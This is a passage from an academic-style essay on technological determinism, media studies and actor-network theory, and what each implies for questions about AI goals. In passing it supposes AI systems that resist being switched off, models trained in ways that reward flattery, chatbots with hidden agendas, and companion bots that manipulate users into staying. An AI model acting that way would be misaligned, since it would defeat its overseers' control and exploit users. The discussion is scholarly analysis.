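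Hughes thought the balance shifts with time. A young system is fairly easy to shape. As it grows, it acquires expensive plant, along with trained staff, suppliers and political allies who have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes called this "technological momentum". In 1969 he gave the example of BASF, a German chemical company that had learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. The First World War left BASF with large plants and many specialists in high-pressure processes, and it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil. In 1933 IG Farben, the group to which BASF by then belonged, accepted a contract from Hitler's government that guaranteed the petrol's price.

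This resembles Winner's account of an organisation searching for a new mission, but Hughes says more about when to expect it. Hughes thought a shock, such as the 1973 oil embargo, could break a system's momentum. Because momentum builds as a system grows, a society has most control over a technology early on, when it knows least about the consequences.

### Three senses of determinism

In a 1990 article, reprinted in 1994, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three views that people called determinism. In the "nomological" sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology leave only one possible future for society, whatever people want. In the "normative" sense, technology looks autonomous because people have let efficiency and productivity replace political and moral judgement. The third sense is only that technology has unintended consequences, which people can't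 fully foresee or control. Bimber thought only the nomological sense deserved the name, because the normative one depends on people's attitudes and the third includes no law that fixes what will happen.

Histories like that of the bicycle count against nomological determinism. If several designs were still possible in 1885, the technology of that year did not by itself determine what came next. Klein and Kleinman state the general lesson in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), which is that whatever design emerges could have been different. This is hard to prove because history runs only once. Cyclists did take other designs seriously in the 1880s, but that doesn't prove they would still have been riding high-wheelers in 1920, and the race results suggest that they would not.

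It is also unclear how many scholars ever held the nomological view. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that such determinists exist outside popular media. Even the economist Robert Heilbroner, who is often called a determinist, added social qualifications to his rule of thumb that machines make history. Dotson classes Ellul and Winner as normative determinists, who blamed society for failing to subject technology to political scrutiny. He concludes that decades of constructivist research were aimed at the wrong target politically.

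The case studies do not refute normative determinism, and may even support it, since they trace technology to human choices and a society can choose badly or by default. In Dotson's example, American officials and companies in the mid-twentieth century used the word "agribusiness" to present large-scale industrial farming as the inevitable next stage. As more people accepted this, farm policy shifted towards subsidies for corporations, which helped bring that stage about.

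Sally Wyatt made a related argument in her 2008 handbook chapter *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*. She thought scholars could no longer dismiss determinism as crude or as false consciousness, because it was part of how people talked about technology and helped put technology beyond political control. She distinguished several kinds, including a "justificatory" one, which managers use when they say that new machines leave them no choice but to cut jobs. The idea still appears in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), which opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that the belief in technology as the driver of history has real consequences when influential people hold it.

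The claim about unintended consequences also still holds. Even a thorough history of the snowmobile's design would not cover its effect on the Sámi herders' reindeer.

### Winner's objection

Winner said much the same in his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that constructivists explained how artefacts arise but lost interest once the artefacts began to change people's lives. In his view, they studied the groups that took part in a design dispute and overlooked those who had no say in it. He also said they ignored deeper cultural or economic causes and any dynamics of technology itself, and refused to judge whether a technology was good or bad.

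The tomato harvester illustrates his worry. Engineers and large growers decided its design, so a study of the groups involved might overlook the farmworkers, who took no part in the design but were most of the people the machine harmed.

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (c. 1997), the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey judged that most of these complaints concern the scope of constructivism, not its method. Constructivists could answer that they set out to explain technical change and can do so without studying its effects. Only the complaint about deeper causes challenges their explanations. If economic pressure decides which groups can take part, a study of how those groups negotiated misses the main cause.

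Constructivists also changed their practice. Some began to study excluded groups, using the notion of a "technological frame", the knowledge, goals and habits through which a group understands a machine. Bijker also used the notion to study technology's effects on society. When American companies settled on the high-intensity fluorescent lamp, several groups had to adopt new theories and practices, and he counted these changes in their frames as the lamp's social impact. In 1995 he also conceded, in terms close to Hughes's, that groups can invest so much in a settled artefact that nobody can easily change it, and that from then on, "naively spoken", it may determine social development.

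Brey also noticed that the label "social constructivism" covered different views. "Strong" constructivists, including Pinch and Bijker, keep to the symmetry rule and attribute no properties, powers or effects to a machine itself. They struggle to explain unintended effects, because they attribute every effect to how people have interpreted the machine. "Mild" constructivists, such as MacKenzie and Wajcman, accept that machines have properties and effects but hold that these depend on the social setting. Brey treats actor-network theory as a separate kind because it counts objects among the actors. Winner's criticisms are most effective against strong constructivism.

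Bijker argued that learning that a technology could have turned out differently helps citizens politically. Brey found no convincing evidence that this knowledge helps the weak more than the strong. He cites the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who had found powerful people using constructivist studies to promote their own interests.

### The empirical turn

Pinch and Bijker had called the philosophy of technology "rather disappointing" and wanted it to adopt more realistic models. Brey partly agreed, saying that philosophers wrote about "technology" and "humanity" in general and relied on factual claims about technical change that they had not checked.

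Around 2000 many philosophers accepted this criticism and began to write less about Technology as a whole and more about particular artefacts and engineering practices. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers named this change in a collection, *The Empirical Turn in the Philosophy of Technology* (2000). Hans Achterhuis used the same phrase for a book on six American philosophers, including Winner. Peter-Paul Verbeek later made an observation about ultrasound scans in pregnancy that Ellul's theory of technique could not have produced. The scan presents the fetus as a patient separate from the mother, and it can make parents responsible for a decision about abortion that they would not otherwise have faced.

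The turn made philosophers better at studying existing machines but gave them less reason to discuss hypothetical ones. The Singularity Institute opened the same year that Kroes and Meijers's collection appeared, and its founders were thinking about an AI system that nobody knew how to build. That must have looked like a step backwards to philosophers who had just learned to distrust sweeping claims about technology in general.

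### Dafoe's defence

*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is the most thorough defence of determinism in an STS journal. Dafoe first examined how scholars used the term. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and reviewed the 20 highest-ranked references from each. He found that scholars used the term mainly to dismiss other people's claims and seldom to describe their own.

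His search would have missed anyone who held determinist views without using the word, and Google Scholar tends to rank much-cited work highly. The review is therefore good evidence of how the best-known articles used the term, but weak evidence of what scholars believed. It does not address whether determinism is true.

Dafoe proposed using "technological determinism" more broadly, for claims that put greater emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. On this reading, determinism is a matter of degree, and determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions. The most important condition is the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one design over twenty years sees how inventors, customers and accidents shaped it, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries sees farming, writing and gunpowder spread and change almost everything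 they reach.

The historian Thomas Misa had already noticed that scholars who take a large-scale view give machines a causal role, while those who study the small scale do not. This may be because determinism is truer at large scales, or because large-scale history only looks determined when historians leave out the disputes and failures. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what could make large-scale change predictable when small-scale change is not.

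Dafoe's answer is military and economic competition. People may be free to refuse a technology, but if it gives their rivals a large advantage, those who refuse will lose wars or markets, and then either imitate the rivals or disappear. Japan illustrates this. In the seventeenth century its rulers restricted the making of guns, and could do so because they faced few serious threats from abroad. In 1853 American warships arrived, and within about twenty years Japan was buying modern weapons, building railways and conscripting an army, and had abolished most of the samurai's privileges. Japanese leaders argued bitterly over these changes and chose them, but Japan probably would not have stayed independent if it had kept its old weapons.

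Dafoe calls this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism" and treats it as a special case of a wider theory in which different arrangements of people and machines arise and some win out. He thinks constructivist accounts fit into the wider theory too. They fit surprisingly well, because Pinch and Bijker had already described the bicycle's development as an alternation of variation and selection. In their account, groups of users select designs according to what the bicycle means to them, whereas in Dafoe's, selection comes from competition between rivals, regardless of what a technology means to anyone.

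The theory risks being circular, because it can explain anything if the proof that a technology gave an advantage is that it spread. It needs a measure of military or economic advantage that doesn't depend on whether the technology spread. Historians could also test its prediction that people will have more choice where competition is weak, or where rivals can agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. The theory doesn't require technology to have a will or a direction of its own, since the pressure comes from the rivals.

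Dafoe later became a leading figure in AI governance, founding the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and then moving to DeepMind. In a 2020 essay on the risks of advanced AI, he included the possibility that competition would wear away the things people value, applying the mechanism he described in 2015 to the future.

### Determinism and machine goals

Even if the constructivists are right about every machine they studied, their findings don't rule out a machine that can pursue a goal. One of their best histories, MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), illustrates this. It showed that nuclear missiles became more accurate because particular engineers and officers wanted accuracy, promoted it and won arguments against people who thought it unnecessary or dangerous, not through some natural course of technical progress. The resulting guidance system measures the missile's motion,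 works out how far it is off course and steers it back. By Kenton and colleagues' test, it is no more an agent than a thermostat, because it would not adapt if someone reversed its controls. But if engineers built a missile that did adapt, the arguments that led to it would not make it any less able to do so.

Determinism is a claim about what causes technical and social change over years or centuries. Whether a machine pursues goals is a question about that machine, and people can test it directly. Someone could consistently believe both that AI companies were free to build something else and that what they built will resist correction.

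Strong constructivism keeps scholars from judging whether a machine has goals, though it doesn't supply an argument against machine goals. A scholar who keeps to the symmetry rule treats "this model has goals" as one social group's interpretation and "this model is only a tool" as another's, and explains both without taking sides. That is a reasonable way to write the history of a dispute, but it rules out saying either that the machine has goals or that it has none. Mild constructivists don't have this difficulty, since they accept that machines have properties.

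The histories count against a common argument about AI, that somebody is bound to build highly capable, goal-directed systems and so the rest of us can only prepare. Companies decide whether to train a model to work alone for days or to answer one question at a time, and customers, investors and governments influence that decision. If Dafoe is right, competition may leave companies less choice than the history of the bicycle suggests. But the histories don't count against the claim that a system with certain goals would resist being switched off, because that claim is about what would happen if somebody built one, and its truth doesn't depend on whether building one is inevitable.

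## How did media scholars come to study perceived agency?

Media scholars had their own argument about determinism, which began with Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he wrote that "the medium is the message", meaning that a medium changes society through the new scale, pace or pattern it brings into people's lives, and that what people use it for hardly matters.

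His clearest example is electric light, which has no content unless it spells out a brand name. People therefore don't notice that it is a medium, but it changes when and where they can gather, whether they use it for brain surgery or night baseball. The railway likewise created new kinds of cities, work and leisure in hot and cold countries, whatever the trains carried.

McLuhan counted any technology that extends the human body or senses as a medium, not only the press and broadcasting. He thought electric media had extended the nervous system, and that the final phase would be "the technological simulation of consciousness". He meant that human knowledge would spread to the whole of society, though the phrase sounds like a forecast of AI. He saw the simulated mind as another extension of people, not as something that might have its own aims.

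McLuhan also attacked the idea that tools are neutral. David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcasting company RCA, had said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves. McLuhan replied that one could say the same of the smallpox virus, and called Sarnoff's remark "the voice of the current somnambulism". Winner used the same image of sleepwalking two decades later.

### Williams's reply

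The best-known reply was *Television* (1974) by Raymond Williams, a Welsh literary scholar who had reviewed programmes every month for the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. Williams began with the common claim that television has altered our world, and found nine things people might mean by it. Some meant that researchers invented television and it then changed society, a view called technological determinism. Others meant that society was changing anyway and television happened to be available, so without it "we would still be manipulated or mindlessly entertained", only in some other way. Williams rejected both views because they assume that inventions arise by themselves.

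Williams's own history starts from what people wanted. In 1816 the Admiralty told an English inventor that it had no interest in an electric telegraph. Once the railways needed fast signalling, engineers developed a working system, from 1837. Television took much longer, although inventors foresaw it in the nineteenth century and were already looking for ways to build it. Williams concedes that part of the delay was technical, since some of the necessary components did not exist before 1914, but he attributes more of it to money. Business and transport were organised to pay for the communications they needed before anyone was organised to pay for a new kind of home entertainment and news.

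Williams agreed with McLuhan that speech, print and television differ in important ways. But he objected that if a medium has the same effect whoever controls it, there is no point in arguing about who should control it. Instant transmission around the world was technically possible, but existing authorities selected and controlled nearly everything transmitted, so McLuhan mistook a technical fact for a social one when he described a "global village". Williams added that the people who ran the networks were naturally delighted with the theory, though that doesn't make it false. His point about selection is stronger because it identifies a cause that McLuhan had left out.

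Williams also didn't think that those in charge get whatever they intend. He described determination as "the setting of limits and the exertion of pressures", which influence what people do but don't fully decide it. He gave the example of Britain's ruling class, which decided early in the industrial revolution to teach working people to read but not to write, so that they could follow instructions and study the Bible. But anyone who could read the Bible could also read the radical press.

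In this example the plan failed because the readers had purposes of their own. Williams's other cases are similar. A government pays to develop an explosive, and revolutionaries use it against the government. Whenever a technology departs from its makers' intentions, it is because other people are using it for their own purposes. The technology limits what people can do and gives them opportunities, but it never determines their purpose.

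### Why Williams's side prevailed

Williams's position became the default in much of the field. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, a guide for students, Chandler counts McLuhan among the determinists and warns that modern sociologists often use "deterministic" as a term of abuse. Cascajosa Virino, in course notes for a Spanish university, calls Williams's book one of the foundational texts of television studies. Meanwhile, McLuhan's reputation sank. According to the *Introduction to the MIT Press Edition* of his book, excitement about the book did not outlast his death at the end of 1980, and few of those who had explained his ideas understood them.

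Williams probably also won because he gave researchers questions they could investigate, such as who owned a broadcaster, who regulated it and who paid for it. Nobody knew how to measure the changes in the balance of the human senses that McLuhan described. From the 1980s, constructivist studies of bicycles and missiles gave media scholars further reasons to look for the people behind a technology. Williams and McLuhan were closer than the textbook contrast suggests, however. According to *The Technology is not the Cultural Form?*, Williams was trying to recover an early promise in McLuhan's work that he thought McLuhan had lost.

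The main exception was the German literary scholar Friedrich Kittler, who opened *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986) with the claim that media determine our situation. One of his examples is Nietzsche, who bought an early typewriter in 1882 because his sight was failing. Kittler argued that the machine helped change Nietzsche's prose from arguments to aphorisms. He paid more attention to the insides of machines than most media scholars did, and later argued that all software reduces to voltages in hardware. But he studied how circuits limit what people can write and think, and did not ask whether a circuit could pursue a goal.

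Neil Postman, an American critic influenced by McLuhan, came closer to treating machines as agents in his wording. He described a "Frankenstein syndrome" in which people build a machine for a limited purpose and then discover that it has "ideas of its own". He meant that the machine changes people's habits of mind.

### Politeness to a computer

McLuhan and Williams wrote about media that carry messages between people. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues in Stanford's communication department began to study how people behave when alone with a computer. In a 1992 talk at Stanford, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass reported that even people who knew computers well judged them by social rules, such as valuing praise from others over self-praise. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) added that people treated different computer voices as distinct agents.

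Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber brought the work together in a 1994 paper, also called *Computers Are Social Actors*, which reported five experiments. The most famous one tested whether people are as polite to a computer as they are to a person. A student asked how a lesson went, for example, will probably give a kinder answer to the teacher than to somebody else.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes an experiment on how students rate a computer ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"). Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer told every student that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the session on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room, with only ten students in each group. Those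 who used the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 for the others. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that they were telling white lies.

The result was more surprising because the program had no face, voice or name and never called itself "I". *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) concluded more generally that "media equal real life", for everyone and without effort. Its explanation was that for most of human history anything that behaved socially was alive, and usually human, so people evolved automatic responses to social cues and had no separate set for machines.

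Nass had called this anthropomorphism in 1992, but he and Reeves later insisted that it wasn't, because they took anthropomorphism to mean believing that a thing has human characteristics. Participants in the experiments denied being polite to a computer and thought the idea absurd, but their ratings showed that they had been. The results therefore don't show that people think computers have minds.

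Perhaps the students were being polite to the programmer rather than the computer. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) tested this by giving everyone the same session but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people always have the programmer in mind, the two groups should respond alike. They responded differently, which suggests that people respond to the machine itself.

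The experimenters kept the computer's behaviour the same for everyone, so any difference in the results had to come from the people. That design was right for their question, but it meant they could not learn anything about the computer from the results.

### The replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in the Netherlands in 2022, using the original scripts and 132 participants, most of them young women. The original difference between the two groups did not reappear. Both gave an average score of 5.7, and their answers varied by about the same amount.

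The sample was easily large enough to detect an effect as big as the original, though it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers as social actors only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, and a machine that taught and praised them was new to them. If that is right, people will eventually stop responding socially to chatbots too.

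The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared results from two different decades, not a new machine with an old one. The original study had ten students in each group, so the effect it found may have been exaggerated or due to chance. Heyselaar also notes that people now assume all computers are connected, so participants in the next room may have been polite too. The scores are compatible with that, since both Dutch groups were about as generous as the polite group at Stanford, but the Dutch students may just have liked the lesson more.

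Later researchers have interpreted the result in different ways. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts that the effect fades but expects it to hold for chatbots, which are still new and give far more social cues than desktop computers did. *One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate to robots than to other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. The claim that everyone always treats machines as people looks wrong, but there is little doubt that some people respond socially to some machines.

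### Machines as communicators

By the late 2010s people were talking to voice assistants at home, and some communication researchers thought their discipline could no longer treat technology as just a channel between people. Guzman and Lewis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, set out a programme for human-machine communication, the study of how people create meaning with machines. The programme has three parts: how people make sense of a device as a communicator; how they relate to it and, through it, to themselves and others; and what happens to the boundaries between human, machine and communication.

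Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, apply the idea to what they call communicative AI, which is AI designed to be a communicator rather than a mere mediator. Unlike a printing press, a program that writes a news story and answers readers' questions about it is a communicator in this sense. Some scholars wanted to keep the older idea of a medium. *Communicating through or communicating with*, a review essay on the new field, suggests that media history already has ideas of a medium richer than that of a mere channel.

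Guzman and Lewis wrote a research agenda and measured nothing themselves. Researchers who follow it generally use interviews, surveys or experiments to ask people how they see a device. In this research, a machine is an agent if it takes the role of a communicator. The third part of the agenda, which Guzman and Lewis call metaphysical, is mainly about how machines unsettle the categories people use, rather than what a machine really is.

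S. Shyam Sundar, Nass's co-author on the programmer study, uses "agency" to mean something more like control. *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020) examines how far the user directs an interaction and how far the machine does. When a video app chooses the next clip, the machine has more agency and the viewer less. But if the viewer uses the app's suggestions to find things faster, both may gain agency.

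Sundar describes two routes by which AI affects people. Suppose a teenager reports a bullying message and the site replies that an AI system reviewed it. On the "cue" route, the label alone triggers a belief about machines, such as that they are impartial or that they miss sarcasm. On the "action" route, the teenager learns about the system by using it, perhaps by appealing and getting a different answer. Penn State, his university, quotes him describing the framework as an attempt to look systematically at how AI could influence its users psychologically.

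Researchers therefore mostly measure what users believe about machines. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale for how strongly a person holds such beliefs, and grouped the labels people apply to machines under headings such as expert, rigid and fair. Brandtzaeg, You and colleagues (2023), in *"Good" and "Bad" Machine Agency in the Context of Human-AI Communication*, extended Sundar's theory to ChatGPT and defined machine agency as the ability of machines to act autonomously and interact with users. That definition describes the machine, so a questionnaire for users can't establish whether a machine meets it.

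Psychologists who study "mind perception" use a definition still closer to the alignment community's. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) builds on a 2007 survey by Heather Gray and colleagues, who asked people about the mental faculties of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to sense and feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). An alignment researcher could accept this definition of agency almost unchanged, but the survey measures people's beliefs about whether a robot can plan, which may be wrong.

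### Agency as a licence

Sociologists who see agency as a status, as Timaite and Castelle do, have a reason to take people's opinions seriously, because it is people who grant that status. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) describe it as a kind of licence to act, which not everyone is in a position to grant.

Driverless cars come close to a literal case of agency as a status that others grant. California gave several companies permits to run cars without a human driver, and in 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits after an accident. The cars lost their status, but their software could still steer them around an obstacle as well as before. Anicker and colleagues' definition of agency captures the change in status, while the alignment community's captures the ability that remained, and a regulator needs to know about both.

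Anicker and Flaßhoff also ran an experiment with ChatGPT, described in *Common-sense attributions of AI agency* (2024), the study that Timaite and Castelle cite. Its split result is what one would expect while a society hasn't yet settled a machine's status. The experiment fits the theory less well in that it recorded the impressions of individuals, and one person's impression can't give a machine that status. To show that ChatGPT had it, researchers would have to look at what courts, employers and professional bodies let it do. *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, by Jia, Wu and Sundar, takes up the further question of whom people blame when a machine fails.

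### What these methods can find

*Types, methods, and evaluations of artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of research on AI in public communication, finds that most of it is about people's attitudes to AI and their interaction with it. Researchers mainly use surveys and experiments with human participants, and often don't define AI.

These methods work well for studying deception and attachment insofar as these are things that happen to people. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked for a month with Day, a chatbot whose makers gave it its own motives for the conversations. The researchers then showed participants the chatbot's goals and strategies and studied their reactions. Researchers can learn more about trust from a month of real use than from a single laboratory session, but 22 people are too few to estimate how common any reaction is.

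The researchers could reveal Day's agenda because they had written it. A company also writes instructions for its commercial model, but training may have produced tendencies that nobody wrote down or intended. Interviews with users would show whether they suspected an agenda and how they felt about it, but not whether the model had one.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) replaced human participants with language models playing the users, because real people can't be assigned a personality at random. Nine of the thirteen characteristics it varied made the simulated users more likely to treat the assistant as having a mind. A need for relationships had a clear effect, as theory predicts, while attitudes specific to AI mattered least. Since no people took part, these results are only hypotheses about people. The study also found that the assistant's style affected how much mind it attributed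 to itself. But this measures how a model describes itself, which may have little to do with what it would do to reach a goal.

Some social scientists have a theoretical reason not to look for goals in the machine. Lindgren and Holmström (2020), in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, hold that people create AI and so encode it with human intentions, which makes it dependent on humans rather than fully autonomous. This is Williams's approach applied to AI, and it works well for explaining who wanted a system and why. But it assumes that the encoding works. If a company intends its model to be honest but trains it on ratings that reward flattery, the company's intentions are a poor basis for predicting what the model will do.

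Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with its users whenever they say goodbye. A media researcher can measure whether users stay longer, feel guilty or believe that the chatbot misses them, and these effects matter even if it has no aims. But a fixed script that prints a sad message at every goodbye could produce the same results as a system that has learned to keep people talking. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need something like Kenton and colleagues' test. For instance, they could pair the chatbot with users who leave sooner when it pleads and see whether it tries something else. The subject of that experiment would be the chatbot, but media researchers have designed their scales and interviews for people.

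## Why did theories of acting objects not lead to worry about AI goals?

Media researchers mostly studied how people respond to machines. Actor-network theory went further and treated the machines themselves as actors. It took shape in the early 1980s, mainly at the Paris School of Mines, and became one of the best-known approaches in STS. Its followers wrote almost nothing about machines with aims of their own, although one might have expected them to be among the first to ask what goals an AI system could have. Lucy Suchman and Harry Collins, two STS scholars who did write at length about AI, belonged to other schools and were mainly interested in its limits.

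Much of the explanation lies in what actor-network theorists mean by acting, and their two most famous cases show this best.

### Scallops and fishermen

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who tried to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. By the early 1970s, overfishing, starfish and several hard winters had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, and the catch at St Brieuc was falling too. The researchers had seen a remedy in Japan, where growers hung collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae anchored themselves to the collectors and grew out of reach of predators. The growers later sowed the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them after two or three years. Nobody knew whether the larvae of the French species also anchored themselves.

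Callon divides what followed into four overlapping "moments". In "problematisation", the researchers defined the problem in a way that made them indispensable. They argued that everyone first had to find out how the larvae anchor if the fishermen were to earn a living in the long run, other scientists were to gain knowledge, and the scallops were to survive. Callon calls this question an "obligatory passage point".

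The next step was "interessement", placing something between an ally and whatever might draw it away. The researchers lowered lines of fine-meshed bags into the bay to shield the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, they used meetings and graphs of the shrinking stock.

"Enrolment" means getting each party to accept its role, and this took longest with the larvae. Parasites and tides disturbed the lines. The larvae anchored best in the inner bay, where the currents were weak. They grew slowly on straw or broom, which kept water from circulating. Callon describes this as negotiating with the scallops. Other scientists accepted the results once the researchers had acknowledged earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

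Finally, in "mobilisation", a few came to stand for many. When the researchers presented their figures at Brest in November 1974, about a hundred larvae were enough to convince their colleagues that the species anchors. Callon compares counting larvae to counting votes because the fishermen's delegates, like the larvae, represented a silent majority.

Then both the scallops and the fishermen defected. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the first young scallops, which the researchers had moved to a protected part of the seabed.

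Callon uses the same words for the fishermen and the larvae throughout, and in his account both betray their spokesmen. He follows a rule he calls "generalised symmetry", which forbids sociologists to change vocabulary when they move from people to things. It extends the older rule that Pinch and Bijker applied to bicycles. Generalised symmetry is a rule about description, and Callon says his choice of vocabulary is no more valid than any other.

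Callon denies in a footnote that he is attributing intentions to the scallops. He writes that the reasons for their conduct "matter little", whether these lie in their genes or in a divine plan, and that all that counts is how the people involved define what the scallops do. He treats the fishermen in the same way, as people whom the researchers deem to follow their short-term interests. Generalised symmetry therefore leaves minds out of the explanation for both the scallops and the fishermen.

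This is a drawback even in St Brieuc Bay. A stronger barrier around the young scallops might have kept starfish out for good, but the fishermen could have cut it, come at night or elected new delegates. Predicting which barriers will hold requires knowing which parties will look for a way round them. Callon was trying to trace how three researchers came to speak for a whole bay, not to predict anything, and his method works well for that.

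### Doors and keys

Latour first wrote about the door closer in a 1988 article, using the pen name Johnson. The longer 1992 version begins with a wall. People could get through it by knocking a hole and bricking it up again behind them, but a hinged door reduces that work to a push. Latour calls this "delegation", which means handing a task over to a thing or another person.

Visitors leave the door open, and a porter may fall asleep. A strong spring closes the door every time but slams it in people's faces, so visitors have to learn to be quick and not to follow one another too closely. Latour calls such a demand on users a "prescription". A hydraulic closer requires less of visitors, but the one in Paris broke down, and the door was open when Latour walked past, despite a note asking people to shut it "for God's sake". Latour observes that the note's writers had given up on human discipline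 and then on the machine, and had turned to God.

Latour calls the hinge, the spring, the porter and the visitor "actants". The term comes from semiotics, the study of signs, where it covers anything that acts in a story, such as a prince, a sword or a storm. He reserves "actor" for whatever people treat as the source of an action. The hospital in Beaune where he was born has a sixteenth-century roasting spit driven by a heavy stone, with a little smiling figure that seems to turn the handle. The stone is an actant, but children who believe the little man turns the spit treat him as the actor.

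Latour also writes that objects have "programmes of action", which sounds more like having goals. His best example is a key from Berlin. After unlocking the front door, a tenant cannot pull the key back out, and has to push it through the lock and relock the door from the other side to retrieve it. The key's programme of action is "relock the door behind you". But Latour defines such a programme as a set of written instructions that an analyst can substitute for the object, so it is part of the analyst's description and need not exist in the key.

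The key also does nothing when its programme fails. A badly behaved tenant can turn the lock while the door is still open, and the door then won't close. The key had no hole for a ring and wore through people's pockets, so blacksmiths invented a special holder. Latour's stories are full of obstacles, but people nearly always find the ways round them. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about the thermostat, that any agency lies in the device together with its makers. By contrast, a model that rewrites its own plan when a command fails does part of the work that blacksmiths had to do for the key.

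### Collins and Yearley's objection

*Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) attacked both cases. Collins was the leading figure in the "Bath school", which studied how scientists settle disputes. *The Mangle of Practice* (Pickering, 1993) summarises the objection as a dilemma. Sociologists can treat statements about scallops as human products and explain how people came to accept them, which is what sociologists of science already did. Or they can say what the scallops themselves did, but then they have to rely on marine biologists, who have the instruments and training. With the second option, a theory that looked radical gives scientists back the authority that sociologists had spent years questioning.

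The door closer raises the same difficulty, because everyday knowledge of doors is enough to work out what would happen without it. Latour concedes in a note that such thought experiments have dangers, and says he uses them only to outline a way of describing objects.

Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, took the charge to be that they were bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. That was a serious accusation in a field that had largely defined itself against determinism. According to Pickering, they replied that Collins and Yearley were wrong to offer only two choices. Actants, in the semiotic sense, are not confined to either nature or society. In a text, an actant can start as a social construct, become a real entity and change back, and the analyst can follow it without deciding in advance which it is.

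Pickering finds this turn to semiotics ingenious but calls it a kind of retreat. Actor-network theory was attractive because it drew attention to what machines and substances do, and semiotics leads back to what people write about them. He is right. An actant in this sense is a role in a description, and studying descriptions cannot establish whether an AI system will look for another route when someone blocks the first.

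Collins and Yearley were right that somebody has to examine the scallops. But sociologists could learn the biology or work with biologists, so the dilemma doesn't show that they must avoid such questions. In practice, neither side had its own way of finding out what a machine was doing.

### Pickering and Verbeek

Pickering wanted to keep "material agency", the capacity of instruments, machines and substances to do things in the world. He avoided the dilemma by looking at research while it is under way. At that stage the scientists don't know what their materials will do either, so a sociologist who follows them doesn't have to defer to them. He cites the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. In early trials it came out positive in only 15 to 20 per cent of confirmed cases, and researchers adjusted the procedure until it succeeded in at least 70 per cent. Pickering calls this process,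 in which materials resist and scientists adapt and try again, "the mangle".

Pickering's account describes well how companies develop AI models, since developers often discover what a model does only by running it. But he also wrote that humans differ from nonhumans because human actions have intentions behind them, while the behaviour of "quarks, microbes, and machine tools" does not. He was right about those examples, but he applied the distinction to all nonhumans, so his account did not allow for a machine that plans.

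Pickering came closer to the subject in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of British scientists who had built adaptive machines since the 1940s. One such machine, Ross Ashby's "homeostat", changed its own wiring at random when disturbed, until it was stable again. Pickering admired these machines as a lesson in living with a world that nobody can fully know or control, and did not treat them as early versions of a hazard.

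The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek also drew on Latour. In *What Things Do* (2005), he argued that technologies "mediate" between people and the world by shaping what people perceive and how they act. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he attributed a kind of intentionality to artefacts, meaning that they direct people, as a speed bump directs drivers to slow down. He denied that artefacts form intentions of their own.

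### Why a cleverer machine is no special case

For Callon and Latour, anything that makes a difference acts, whether or not it has goals, plans or intelligence. A machine that pursues goals is an actor in their theory, but it would have been one without those goals, so learning to plan doesn't change its status.

Latour describes slowing down on a motorway for what looked like a man waving a red flag but was a machine. He suggests that engineers could give it electronic eyes so that it waves only when a car approaches, or make it wave faster when drivers don't obey. An alignment researcher would notice that the second version changes its behavior when it fails to slow drivers down, though only in one fixed way. Latour treats it as one more option on a scale that also includes a plain flag, a road sign and a speed bump, and he is interested in how engineers move tasks along that scale.

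The door closer's strike is similar. Latour explains in an endnote that the spring had failed, but he also jokes about what the closer could be demanding, perhaps a pension or time off. His theory doesn't need an answer, because "on strike" applies equally to a broken spring and to a machine that stops work to get something. Alignment researchers seriously ask a similar question about what a machine might want.

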